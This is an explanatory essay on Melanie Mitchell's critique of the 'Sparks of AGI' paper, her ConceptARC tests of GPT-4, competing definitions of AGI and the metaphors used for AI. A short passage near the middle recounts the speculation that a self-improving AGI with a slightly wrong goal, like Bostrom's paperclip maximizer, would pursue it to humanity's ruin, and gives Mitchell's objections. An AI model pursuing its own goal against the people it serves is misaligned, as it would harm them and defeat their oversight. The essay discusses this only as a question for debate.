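# Melanie Mitchell on what AGI means and who can declare it

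## What did Microsoft's "Sparks of AGI" paper claim, and how did Mitchell respond?

Melanie Mitchell is an American computer scientist and a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, a research center for complex systems. She earned her doctorate at the University of Michigan under Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Together they developed Copycat, a program that solves analogies between short strings of letters. She has since studied how people and machines form abstract concepts and apply them to new cases. Her book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019) explains the field to general readers.

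Much of Mitchell's public writing since 2023 concerns large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network that learns to predict the next word of text and is then trained further to converse, write code or solve problems. Researchers usually compare LLMs on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored test items. Several companies that build LLMs aim to create artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly the breadth of human intelligence, though people don't all agree on a precise definition.

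From 2023 to 2025 Mitchell wrote columns on AI for the "Expert Voices" series of the journal *Science*. Mitchell announced several of them in her newsletter. The series included:

- July 2023: *How do we know how smart AI systems are?*
- November 2023: AI's difficulty in understanding the world
- March 2024: the debate over what AGI means
- August 2024: the Turing test and changing ideas of intelligence
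- November 2024: the metaphors people use for AI
- March 2025: whether AI models have learned to reason
- July 2025: why chatbots lie and misbehave, her last column in the series

The July 2023 column answered, in a single sentence, a paper that Microsoft researchers had posted that March.

### The experiments at Microsoft

OpenAI gave Microsoft, its partner and investor, access to GPT-4 in September 2022, half a year before the public release. A limited number of Microsoft staff could use it on condition of secrecy. *Greetings, People Of Earth*, a 2023 This American Life radio program, interviewed several of them and describes the months they spent trying to work out whether the model understood anything. Fourteen researchers, with Sébastien Bubeck as lead author, published the results in the 155-page paper *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*.

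Microsoft's researchers worked with an early version of GPT-4 that had not yet been trained to avoid hate speech and misinformation. Outside experts could not verify the paper's claims for that reason, according to a New York Times story that ran in Khaleej Times as *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*. Microsoft said the public model was less powerful than the one its researchers had tested.

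"Sparks of AGI" took its definition of intelligence from psychology. Bender and Hanna's *A GPT-4 Fanfiction Novella* (2023), the show notes of a podcast by two critics of AI hype, traces the definition to a 1997 editorial. That editorial reprinted a statement by 52 researchers, who described intelligence as a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, grasping complex ideas, learning quickly and learning from experience. The Microsoft paper, as quoted in Axios' *Where AI evolves from here*, defines AGI as systems that show broad capabilities of this sort "at or above human-level."

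In Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* (2023), a podcast from the month the paper was published, Bubeck explained why he and his colleagues did not simply run benchmarks. He did not know what text OpenAI had used to train GPT-4, so he could not rule out data contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes test items or close copies of them. He had direct evidence of it in one case. Google had hidden a code in its BIG-bench suite of tests to detect contamination, and GPT-4 could produce the code. Most benchmarks were also too easy for the model by then. Exams for people have a different flaw, since they don't test abilities that people are assumed to have. GPT-4 outscored every human user on a site of mock Amazon job interviews, but such interviews don't test whether a candidate will remember today's work tomorrow.

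So the team wrote its own questions, looking for ones that nobody had put online. One asked for a stable way to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. ChatGPT, which ran on an older model, proposed balancing the nail on the bottle and placing the eggs on the nail. GPT-4 laid the book flat, arranged the eggs on it in a three-by-three square to spread the weight, and rested the laptop on the eggs. It then put the bottle on the laptop and the nail on the bottle cap, point up. No programmer had given GPT-4 a table of shapes and weights, yet a good answer has to account for several facts at once: eggs are round and fragile, nine of them make a square, and a closed laptop is flat and rigid.

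Bubeck thought of the other famous example in the middle of the night. He asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for producing figures in mathematical papers. Its code drew a crude animal with an oval body, rectangles for legs and a small yellow triangle on its head. His colleague Ece Kamar suspected that the model had memorized a unicorn drawing. The researchers then deleted the horn from the code, turned the animal to face the other way, gave the altered code to GPT-4 in a fresh session, and asked it to put the horn back. GPT-4 placed it on the head. This is a proper and clever control, because a memorized drawing would have been little help in finding the head after the flip, but it tests only one drawing.

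"Sparks of AGI" openly reported GPT-4's failures. The model made elementary mistakes in arithmetic, played tic-tac-toe badly, and said with full confidence that the McDonald's at Seattle's airport was at gate C2, which was wrong. Bubeck thought its lack of planning was more serious. His favorite illustration asks which single digit to change in a sum such as 3 × 7 + 21 × 27 to alter the total in a given way. A person tries the digits one after another, but GPT-4 named a digit without trying any. It usually got the digit wrong and then justified the error, because its wrong answer had become part of the text from which it predicted the next word.

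Bubeck and Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, told the New York Times that they had been unsure how to describe GPT-4's behavior and settled on the title "Sparks of AGI" because they thought it would capture other researchers' imagination. The paper's text is firmer than its title, calling GPT-4 "a significant step towards AGI" and crediting it with "a form of general intelligence." According to the abstract, GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an early, still incomplete version of an AGI system.

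On the podcast, the host distinguished between lowercase and capital-letter AGI, and Bubeck accepted the distinction. He said GPT-4 was lowercase AGI because it could discuss and reason about any topic and could use tools. It was not capital-letter AGI because it started every session with no memory of the last one and could not easily learn a new concept, but he thought it would qualify if memory and learning were added. GPT-4 was therefore not AGI by the paper's own definition, and Bubeck, its lead author, agreed. He did claim that some kind of general intelligence had arrived, and he relied on demonstrations to support that claim.

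Many researchers thought the demonstrations did not support the paper's claim. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told Wired's *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (2023) that the paper "shows some interesting phenomena and then makes some really over-the-top claims." Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University called it an example of big companies using the research paper format for public relations, and pointed out that its introduction describes the approach as subjective and informal. The linguist Emily Bender called it a "fan fiction novella" on the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000.

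### Mitchell's response

Mitchell responded to the paper with a few remarks in the spring and summer of 2023 that were milder than Bender's. She does not seem to have published an extended review of it.

Mitchell's earliest response comes from an interview at the end of March, The Jim Rutt Show's *Melanie Mitchell on AI Measurement and Understanding*. She objected that companies like OpenAI and Microsoft were putting out documents that looked like scientific papers but that outsiders had no way to check. She did not rule out that a language model might acquire a grasp of the physical world, which is what the egg puzzle was meant to reveal. David Krakauer, the president of the Santa Fe Institute and her co-author on a paper about understanding in LLMs, had argued to her that people follow a description of a scene using an inner model of its physics, and that LLMs have no such model. Mitchell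 found this debatable. In her view, experiments were needed to find out whether language alone is rich enough to teach intuitive physics.

In April she told *New Scientist* that the fluency of LLMs "gives the appearance of human-like intelligence" (Cossins, 2023). In her July column, she wrote that Microsoft's researchers had treated a test of physical reasoning as evidence of general intelligence, but when she gave GPT-4 a variant of the same test, "it failed badly."

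Heaven (2023) describes Mitchell's version of the puzzle and GPT-4's answer in *Large language models aren't people*, an article for *MIT Technology Review*. The puzzle used a marshmallow, a toothpick, a glass of water and a bowl of pudding. GPT-4 proposed standing the toothpick in the pudding, putting the marshmallow on its tip and resting the full glass on the marshmallow. It added that the stack might not be very stable.

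Mitchell used a later model than the Microsoft team did, and by Microsoft's account a weaker one. Her objects were also harder to stack, with no book or laptop to rest the others on. And a single answer, good or bad, can't show how often GPT-4 succeeds. But "Sparks of AGI" drew a conclusion about a general ability, which should carry over to similar puzzles such as Mitchell's. A better test would have been to give GPT-4 fifty such puzzles and count the sensible stacks.

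The rest of the column is about why AI test results mislead, and Mitchell gives three reasons.

The first is data contamination. OpenAI had reported high GPT-4 scores on the bar exam and many other tests, and said it had searched the training data for the test questions. Mitchell noted that the search looked for matching strings of text, so it would miss questions that were very similar but not identical. Critics had also found that GPT-4 did much better on coding problems from before 2021, when its training data ended, than on later ones. Heaven reports that when the engineer Horace He tested GPT-4 on problems from the contest site Codeforces, it solved ten out of ten from before the cutoff and none out of ten from after it.

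This objection mostly doesn't apply to the Sparks paper, whose lead author had made the same argument and designed his tasks around it. Some doubt remains, because Bubeck had never seen the body of text he was judging when he said "not online", and some of the team's questions were less original than the one about the eggs. In one that Lee tried, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, Mark moves the cat to a box, and GPT-4 has to state where each of them thinks the cat is. GPT-4 answered correctly and added that the box and the basket think nothing, but psychologists have written about this type of question for decades.

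Mitchell's second reason, brittleness under rewording, applies directly to the Sparks method, because a collection of striking single answers can't show whether a model would still succeed if the questions were changed. A business professor had given ChatGPT an A+ on an exam question. Mitchell wrote a new question that tested the same concept in different words, and the answer was incoherent. Models had the same trouble with puzzles about false beliefs, such as the one about Lee's cat. Michal Kosinski of Stanford had reported that GPT-4 solved nearly all of 40 such tasks, including one about a bag of popcorn with "chocolate" on the label. Other researchers ran controlled variations and concluded that the models were relying on "shallow heuristics." Tomer Ullman of Harvard, for instance, made the bag transparent, so that anyone could see the popcorn, and the older GPT-3 still got the person's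 belief wrong. Kamar conceded to the New York Times that the behaviors her team had seen were "not always consistent."

The third reason is that a system can give right answers for wrong reasons. One image classifier was good at spotting malignant skin tumors partly because photographs of malignant tumors more often included a ruler. A language system reached human level on a reasoning benchmark because the correct options were more likely to contain certain words, such as "not." Such cues cannot explain the egg stack, since an open question has no options to choose from. But informal probing, unlike a benchmark with an answer key, requires somebody to judge whether an answer shows understanding, and people are bad at this. Mitchell recalls ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that filled in sentence templates and still convinced some users that it empathized with them.

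Her remedy, which came from Michael Frank, a psychologist who studies children, was to give several versions of every test item and vary the underlying concept systematically. She and the Microsoft team described dealing with GPT-4 in similar terms. Lee called it "both smarter and dumber than any person you have ever met." Mitchell, looking back on her column in the National Academies' *Just How Intelligent Is Artificial Intelligence?*, spoke of a "weird mix of being very smart and very dumb."

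### People against GPT-4 on ConceptARC

By then, Mitchell's own group had built a test based on Frank's principles. It starts from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, with one grid before a transformation and one after. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Solving the puzzles requires no language, only basic notions of objects, number and shape.

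However, a solver can get one counting puzzle right without understanding counting, so *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) tests each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different," with ten new handwritten puzzles. Each puzzle has three test grids, for 480 grids in all. In one puzzle about sameness, the solver keeps only the objects that share a shape. In another, the solver keeps lines with the same orientation, and in a third, the solver compares two halves of a grid and copies both if they match. The puzzles are deliberately easy for people. The researchers recruited 482 participants online, excluded 67 who failed the simplest items or gave nonsensical explanations, and allowed everyone three guesses per grid. GPT-4 also got three guesses, with the grids written as rows of digits.

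That first study used a bare prompt, which may have given GPT-4 too little information about the task. In *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev (2023) repeated it in November with full instructions and a solved example. They also tested GPT-4V, the version that accepts images, on 48 "minimal" puzzles, the simplest the group could devise.

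| Solver | All 480 test grids | 48 minimal puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| People | 91% | 95% |
| Winner of a 2020 ARC contest | 52% | 81% |
| GPT-4, bare prompt | 19–25% | not tested |
| GPT-4, instructions and solved example | 33% | 65–69% |
| GPT-4V, puzzles as images | not tested | 23–25% |

Where the table gives a range for GPT-4 with text, the two figures come from different settings for the randomness of its output. Its results varied a good deal by concept. With the better prompt, it solved about 60% of the grids that tested top and bottom in two dimensions, but only 13% of those that required extracting an object. People solved 86% of the latter. GPT-4V did far worse with pictures than GPT-4 did with digits, and could not even transcribe the grids consistently. This settled in Mitchell's favor the complaint that it was unfair to give people pictures and the model digits.

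Mitchell and her colleagues concluded that neither version of GPT-4 had robust, humanlike abilities of abstraction, and the scores support that for the GPT-4 of 2023. Two results in the table are reasons to be careful about concluding more. A better prompt alone raised GPT-4's score from 25% to 33%, so the first score partly reflected the prompt. And the contest winner, which easily beat GPT-4, was a program that searched through combinations of 142 hand-written grid operations, which nobody considered a general intelligence. GPT-4 did worse on the grids but could also write a passable legal brief, an ability that a test of one kind of reasoning can't measure, however well made.

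### The case for the Sparks authors

Bubeck answered the demand for consistency before Mitchell published her marshmallow example. He said on the Microsoft podcast that people expect a general intelligence to cope with any environment and to do so optimally, but that humans do neither, and are confused for a week if their surroundings change a little. On this view, a silly stack of pudding and water is the kind of lapse people also have. The reply has some force against anyone who demands perfection, but less against Mitchell, who had asked only that success on one puzzle should predict success on a similar one.

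The novelty of the tasks is a better defense, because GPT-4 generalized to at least some of them. If it had only been retrieving text, it should have failed the task with the eggs and laptop, as ChatGPT did, and should not have found the head of a unicorn that the researchers had turned around.

Later models support what "Sparks of AGI" suggested about where AI was heading, though not its measurement of GPT-4. In November 2023, Mitchell and her colleagues wrote that ARC remained largely unsolved by any AI method. Thirteen months later, she reported in her newsletter that OpenAI's o3 "aces" it, and asked what that meant. Her group then tested o3 and two rival models on ConceptARC in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), this time examining the rules the models stated as well as their answers.

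Bubeck had also said that GPT-4 could not, in 2023, prove theorems that humans did not know how to prove. He said that doing so would be a "very clean and clear demonstration," and he imagined a successor that proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

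## Why does Mitchell say that AGI has no agreed meaning?

Bubeck and his interviewer used two versions of the term AGI to describe GPT-4, one in lowercase and one in capitals. A year later, in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence* (2024), Mitchell wrote that big technology companies and governments were making important decisions based on what they expected of AGI, while AI researchers were still arguing over "whether it means anything coherent at all." The argument had also reached the courts, where a central question in Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI was whether GPT-4 was an AGI.

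### From greasing cars to "cognitive tasks"

Mitchell begins with the founders of AI, who wanted machines as generally intelligent as people and expected to have them soon. Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do." In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as saying that a machine able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight was three to eight years away. Over the next decades researchers instead built narrow systems, such as speech recognition software that takes dictation but can't sensibly reply to it.

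The term AGI came into use as a way of reviving the founders' goal. Mitchell dates it to the early 2000s, but it is a little older. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) trace it to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. His AGI would rival the human brain in complexity and speed, and could be used wherever industry or the military would otherwise need human intelligence. In 2001 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, independently suggested the same term for a book by Ben Goertzel. Goertzel's definition was different, requiring a system with some self-understanding that could learn to solve problems its makers hadn't known about. So the term had two rather different definitions almost from the start.

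Researchers then found that it was much easier to build machines that beat people at chess than machines that fold laundry. According to Mitchell, they responded by narrowing the definition of AGI to "cognitive tasks," which need no body. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind describes AGI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do." OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." Mitchell takes the word "most" to exempt physical work. This exemption isn't explicit in the charter, but Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, also infer it, because OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021.

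Today's companies didn't invent this narrowing, though. By Morris and colleagues' account, Legg and Goertzel were already describing AGI in terms of cognitive tasks when they popularized the term, a couple of decades before ChatGPT. That description left out physical work of the kind Minsky's car-greasing machine would do. Leaving it out was still a choice. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that ranking mental work above physical work is a value judgment, which influences what kind of machines people build. Physical work is also no harder to test. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed that a machine should walk into an average American home and make coffee, and anyone can see whether it has.

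### Intelligence as a score

Mitchell's next complaint is that AI researchers tend to picture intelligence as a single agent maximizing a reward. Current systems do work like this: AlphaGo trained to win at Go, and GPT-4 to predict the next word. But some researchers go further and define intelligence itself this way. The definition she quotes, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments," comes from Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned it into a formula:

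Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π (pi) is the agent, meaning any rule that picks the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward. Because the environment hands out the rewards, it also sets the goal. In a chess environment, the reward comes for winning.
- E is the set of all environments whose behavior a computer program could describe, provided that the total reward never exceeds 1.
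- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment gets. It halves with every extra bit, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit one has a weight of about one in a million.
- Σ (sigma) means that the weighted rewards add up, and the sum, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

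Legg and Hutter's example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Its V is very high for chess and low for everything else, but chess is only one environment and has a small weight. Deep Blue therefore scores below a crude program that keeps a table of which action has led to reward after which observation, because that program can learn a little almost anywhere. Most people would agree with that ranking if asked how *general* the two systems are.

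The formula also has technical problems. No program can compute K, so testers can only approximate Υ. The length of a program also depends on the reference machine that runs it, and twenty extra bits divide a weight by about a million. Legg and Hutter treated this dependence as minor because changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of bits, and few for any reasonable machine. But *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), a short survey of the field, points out that choosing the right machine can make any software agent optimal.

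Mitchell objects to the view of intelligence behind the formula. She writes that a person's goals grow out of innate needs and the society around them, whereas in the formula the reward is fixed in advance. People also think with the help of their bodies and emotions, and their success probably depends more on understanding, coordinating with and learning from others than on "optimization power."

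The formula can accommodate some of this. The set E includes environments full of other agents, and an agent that can't cooperate will collect little reward there. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) make this point about cooperative tasks in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report co-authored by Legg and Hutter. The formula does leave out where goals come from. It also can't be used to define "human-level", because Legg and Hutter did not know how a human would score. They thought a brain so specialized for human senses might not do that well against some learning algorithms.

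Mitchell says that viewing intelligence as optimization leads directly to two famous speculations. The first is that a machine that reaches AGI will optimize its own software and soon become "thousands or millions of times more intelligent than we are." The second is that such a machine, if its goal is slightly wrong, will pursue that goal to our ruin. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, imagined a machine that is asked to make paperclips and turns the whole Earth into them.

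She has an answer to each. If intelligence is a set of entangled abilities that depends on society and culture, a machine may not be able to rewrite its own intelligence easily, just as people can't easily re-engineer their own brains. She also says that greater intelligence gives people *better* insight into what others intend, so it would be strange for a superintelligence to take an order so literally. The second answer is weaker, because understanding what its makers meant wouldn't give a machine a reason to do it, and it could still pursue something else.

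### GPT-4 under four definitions

GPT-4 is a good example of how much the choice of definition matters, because Musk's lawyers and Microsoft's researchers had both applied the term "AGI" to it.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most valuable work. Morris and colleagues, who compared nine definitions in 2023, thought this threshold best matched Level 4 of their own five-level scale. They marked Level 4 "not yet achieved," so by their assessment GPT-4 does not meet OpenAI's definition.

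Morris and colleagues' scale rates both how well a system performs and how widely. At Level 1, "Emerging," a system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person at most cognitive tasks. At Level 2, "Competent," it matches at least the median skilled adult. Levels 3 and 4 require the 90th and 99th percentiles, and a Level 5 system outperforms everybody. Morris and colleagues say that Level 2 is closest to what most people had meant by AGI. They put 2023's chatbots at Level 1, because the chatbots were competent at short essays and simple code but not at mathematics or getting facts right. The Decoder, a German technology news site, names GPT-4 as an example of that level. The full name of Level 1 is "Emerging AGI," so a reader can take GPT-4 to be the lowest grade of AGI or not yet AGI. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports Morris and colleagues' verdict differently, as "Competent"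 narrow AI but not genuine AGI at any level.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI with the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores models out of 100, with up to 10 points for each of ten broad abilities taken from a standard psychological theory of human cognition. GPT-4 gets 27, including 8 for general knowledge, 6 for reading and writing, and 0 for on-the-spot reasoning, vision, hearing and storing long-term memories. GPT-5 gets 57, but still 0 for storing long-term memories.

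A system that scored zero for retaining anything new and full marks everywhere else would still score 90. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether anyone could call such a system generally intelligent. Equal weights are simple, but their weakness is that a total lack of memory lowers the score no more than a total lack of hearing.

One unusual definition comes from a contract. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, the two companies agreed that Microsoft would license "pre-AGI technologies." For years, its commercial rights were to lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI, so someone had to decide when that had happened. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a December 2024 report by The Information on a 2023 agreement between the companies. Under that agreement, OpenAI would have AGI only once its systems could generate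 the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. GPT-4 fails this test too, but for a reason that has little to do with intelligence. OpenAI was losing money at the time and expected no annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*.

OpenAI and Microsoft later dropped the clause. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, and in February 2026 they said that the contract's definition was unchanged. In April, Microsoft (2026) announced new terms, under which it keeps a non-exclusive license through 2032 and OpenAI pays it a share of revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress." The announcement doesn't mention AGI as a trigger for anything. Willison took this to mean that the clause was gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI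 and Microsoft rewrite their deal* states that it is. The same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published new company principles. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), they put less weight on AGI than the 2018 charter did.

GPT-4 met none of the four definitions. In 2023, then, the disagreement over definitions made less practical difference than Mitchell's column might suggest, at least among people who wanted high performance as well as breadth. Two prominent Google figures who cared mainly about breadth had declared that AGI was already here. A stronger system could meet one definition and fail another. One that can't form a lasting memory might still earn $100 billion, and one that matches an educated adult in all ten abilities might earn nothing if the law kept it out of most jobs.

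### The word, the concept and the forecasts

Mitchell's column claims, in close succession, that people disagree about what "AGI" means, that the concept may be incoherent, and that predictions about AGI rest on intuition. These claims need different evidence and are not equally well supported.

People do disagree about what AGI means. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects definitions that range from resourcefulness and reliability comparable to a human's to beating the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. OpenAI alone has used two definitions. The one in *Our vision for the future of AGI*, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans," doesn't mention work or autonomy, as the charter's does. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't expect research to remove the disagreement, because calling behavior "intelligent" both describes and praises it, and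 people praise different things. But people with different views of AI can agree on a definition. Hendrycks's has 33 authors, including Yoshua Bengio, who fears that AI could be catastrophic, and Gary Marcus, who is best known for doubting that language models are intelligent.

Calling AGI incoherent is a much stronger charge, and Mitchell mostly reports it as an open debate rather than asserting it herself. But her own argument tends to support it. She writes that cognitive science has no rigorous definition of general intelligence, and that most cognitive scientists would deny that intelligence is a quantity on a single scale. They see intelligence as a mix of general and specialized abilities, mostly adapted to a particular way of life.

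*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* objects that psychologists who study mental tests do have a definition of general intelligence. People who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, and "general intelligence," or *g*, is the statistical factor that those results share. The correction is fair, but the definition doesn't help much with machines, because it describes how people differ from one another. Abilities that go together in people may not go together in a program. GPT-4, for example, scored 8 out of 10 for knowledge and 0 for reasoning.

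More importantly, AGI doesn't need a single scale. Burnell and colleagues propose testing a system separately on ten faculties, such as learning, attention and social cognition, using private tasks that outsiders have checked, and comparing its results with those of a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. This produces a profile, which is close to Mitchell's own view of intelligence. A profile can show whether a system beats the median adult on all ten faculties, which is a coherent thing to look for, even though profiles often can't settle which of two uneven systems is smarter. But Burnell and colleagues admit that the benchmarks for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition have large gaps.

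Two days after the column appeared, Xu Bowen, a doctoral student working on AGI at Temple University, published a Chinese translation with a response. He belongs to the research community that has used the term longest. He concedes that the field lacks a clear, serious definition, but says that "general" simply meant "not tied to one domain," in a field that was building special-purpose systems. AGI in this sense isn't superintelligence. It isn't a paperclip maximizer either, because researchers in his tradition expect such a system to have many partly learned goals that can conflict and that compete for limited resources. As for bodies, a system may depend on a particular kind of experience and still have a general way of learning, as long as it can master fields that are new to it.

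Xu somewhat overstates Mitchell's claim. He takes her to say that machines can't have intelligence, but she wrote that many who study biology are skeptical. His account of the word is still convincing, but it leaves out what companies care about. "Not tied to one domain" describes a kind of design, and a system could fit that description while being much less intelligent than a person. The definition also doesn't specify when AGI has been achieved, so Microsoft could not have used it to decide when to stop selling OpenAI's models.

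Still, a goal can be real even if its boundary is vague. AGI may be like the destination of a drive to the Bay Area. From far away it is clear where you are going, but as you get close it becomes unclear whether you have arrived. The comparison fits GPT-4 rather well, because GPT-4 was far enough from AGI that it met none of four very different definitions. It also explains why a contract would be the first thing to fail, since lawyers need an exact boundary. But the comparison assumes that the competing definitions describe similar things. The ten-ability score and Burnell's profile probably do, but the $100 billion in profits measures something else entirely.

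Mitchell was right about Simon's and Minsky's forecasts, and she had reason to be wary of a confident "50% chance that we have AGI by 2028." Forecasters now have more data. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly trends, measured with wide error bars: 1.5 times more computing per dollar, 2.5 times more spending on hardware, and algorithms that need a third of the computing for the same result. Together these give roughly tenfold growth a year in what they call effective compute, or a factor of 10 billion if it lasted a decade. It is harder to predict how compute turns into ability, and they allow for anything from linear to exponential growth. Forecasting a date for AGI requires estimates of both, and also a definition, because reaching the 99th percentile of human ability would take longer than reaching the median.

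Her historical argument against intuition also applies to skeptical intuitions about AI, including the column's remark that physical intelligence "will likely elude robots for some time." Simon and Minsky thought general intelligence would be easy. Other scholars thought that chess, translation and conversation would require general intelligence, but machines managed all three without it, because these scholars had underrated what simple methods could do.

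Mitchell ends by wondering whether a science of AI might resemble astrobiology, which makes predictions about life on other planets without having seen any. The comparison is slightly unfair to AI researchers, who can run experiments on what they study. Such a science would need theories built on general principles, and she thinks these theories will eventually settle the meaning of AGI, which lawsuits and media debates can't do. The best-developed candidate for such a theory is the one she criticizes. Genewein and colleagues use the Legg-Hutter score to place the median human, superintelligence and a theoretical upper limit on one continuum, although they say that their use of the score is "not literal" and they don't calculate any of the positions.

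### Who moved the goalposts?

Hendrycks and colleagues call AGI "a constantly moving goalpost," because the criteria shift whenever a machine masters something that people thought required intelligence. Defenders of AI often make the same complaint about skeptics like Mitchell. She answered it in her August 2024 column on the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. She argued that people's ideas of intelligence do change, because machines have shown us that chess and fluent conversation don't require general intelligence.

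This is a good defense when the skeptic can say what was wrong with the old test. Legg and Hutter do so for chess: if the rules changed slightly, Kasparov would still be formidable, while Deep Blue would need its engineers' help. Morris and colleagues observe that language models now pass some versions of the Turing test, and that the test has often measured how easy people are to fool. Mitchell's story about the laundry shows that researchers who hoped to build AGI have also changed the standard, making it easier to meet.

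The defense is much weaker if the skeptic never says what *would* count as AGI. In 2022 Marcus listed five tasks: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing a 10,000-line program without bugs, and turning ordinary mathematical proofs into symbolic form. Morris and colleagues doubt that passing all five would be enough for AGI, but anyone can at least check whether a machine has done them. By 2026 AI was doing the last one at scale. Genewein and colleagues cite a single batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from OpenAI, many with proofs in the formal language Lean. Mitchell's March column has no such list, so even a reader it persuades won't know what a machine would have to do to change her mind.

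## Why does Mitchell think the metaphors for AI matter?

Without an agreed definition of AGI, people compare AI systems with things they already know. Mitchell took up these comparisons in *The metaphors of artificial intelligence* (Mitchell, 2024), published in November 2024, eight months after her column on AGI. She opens with a puzzle from Terrence Sejnowski, a pioneer of neural networks. He wrote in 2023 that it was as if a space alien had suddenly appeared and could "communicate with us in an eerily human way." Some of ChatGPT's behavior looked intelligent, but he asked what kind of intelligence it was if it wasn't human.

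There is no shortage of answers. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* lists 55 analogies for AI, from a brain to an environmental pollutant. Mitchell discussed seven of the most common on the podcast Many Minds (2026), in an interview that drew largely on her column. Five of them are mainly about where an LLM's words come from:

- **Stochastic parrot.** "Stochastic" means random. As Nautilus' *Moving beyond mimicry in artificial intelligence* explains, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues meant that a language model haphazardly stitches together pieces of its training data without understanding them.
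- **Blurry JPEG.** A JPEG is an image file that saves space by discarding detail. On this view an LLM is a compressed copy of the web, and it makes things up where the detail is missing.
- **Role player.** The model has no character of its own. It produces what a certain kind of character would plausibly say.
- **Crowd.** An answer pools what many people have written, so it isn't one speaker's opinion.
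- **Mirror.** The philosopher Shannon Vallor's comparison is that an LLM reflects human thought back at us and has none of its own.

Some of these metaphors are compatible, since a compressed copy of the web could also play roles, but they lead people to expect different things. The parrot comparison is hard to reconcile with GPT-4's drawing of a unicorn, and harder still with the new mathematical proofs of later models. The role-play comparison is consistent with these results because it describes whose voice the model produces, not how capable the model is.

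### The field's own name

Mitchell is more worried about metaphors that people no longer notice. Neil Selwyn, an education researcher, summarizes her column in the National Education Policy Center's *AI … Minding Our Language*. Mitchell uses the label "AI-as-mind" for terms such as "neural networks," "machine learning" and "artificial intelligence" itself.

In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026), Mitchell writes that one could call the field's name "AI's original sin." John McCarthy pushed for "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s, while Herbert Simon and Allen Newell preferred "complex information processing." In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) describes McCarthy's phrase as a marketing term from the start. McCarthy and his colleagues wanted a label that would cover their varied problems, appeal to a funder and distance them from Norbert Wiener's rival field of cybernetics.

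The name can't explain everything, though. Simon wanted the drier one, and he still made his overconfident forecast of 1965.

The Soviet Union is a better test of what a different metaphor would have done, and its history shows that a metaphor can redirect a field, at least when a government enforces it. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Soviet philosophers rejected the analogy between man and machine, and the dominant view in Soviet science became that computers were "tools to think with." Researchers there turned to managing large, complex systems, and the Academy of Sciences did not recognize the label "AI" until 1987. The United States, meanwhile, ran a $1 billion program to build "machines that think."

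The question of whether a system "is" an AGI also relies on the mind metaphor, because it treats the system as one individual with an intelligence to assess. People don't ask whether Wikipedia has reached AGI, because they don't think of it as an individual. Once people do picture an individual, Mitchell argues, it seems natural to give it an IQ test or the bar exam, and testing it this way strengthens the impression that it is one. But examiners assume that a law graduate has not memorized large parts of the internet. Without that assumption, passing is much weaker evidence of how well the candidate would do a lawyer's other work.

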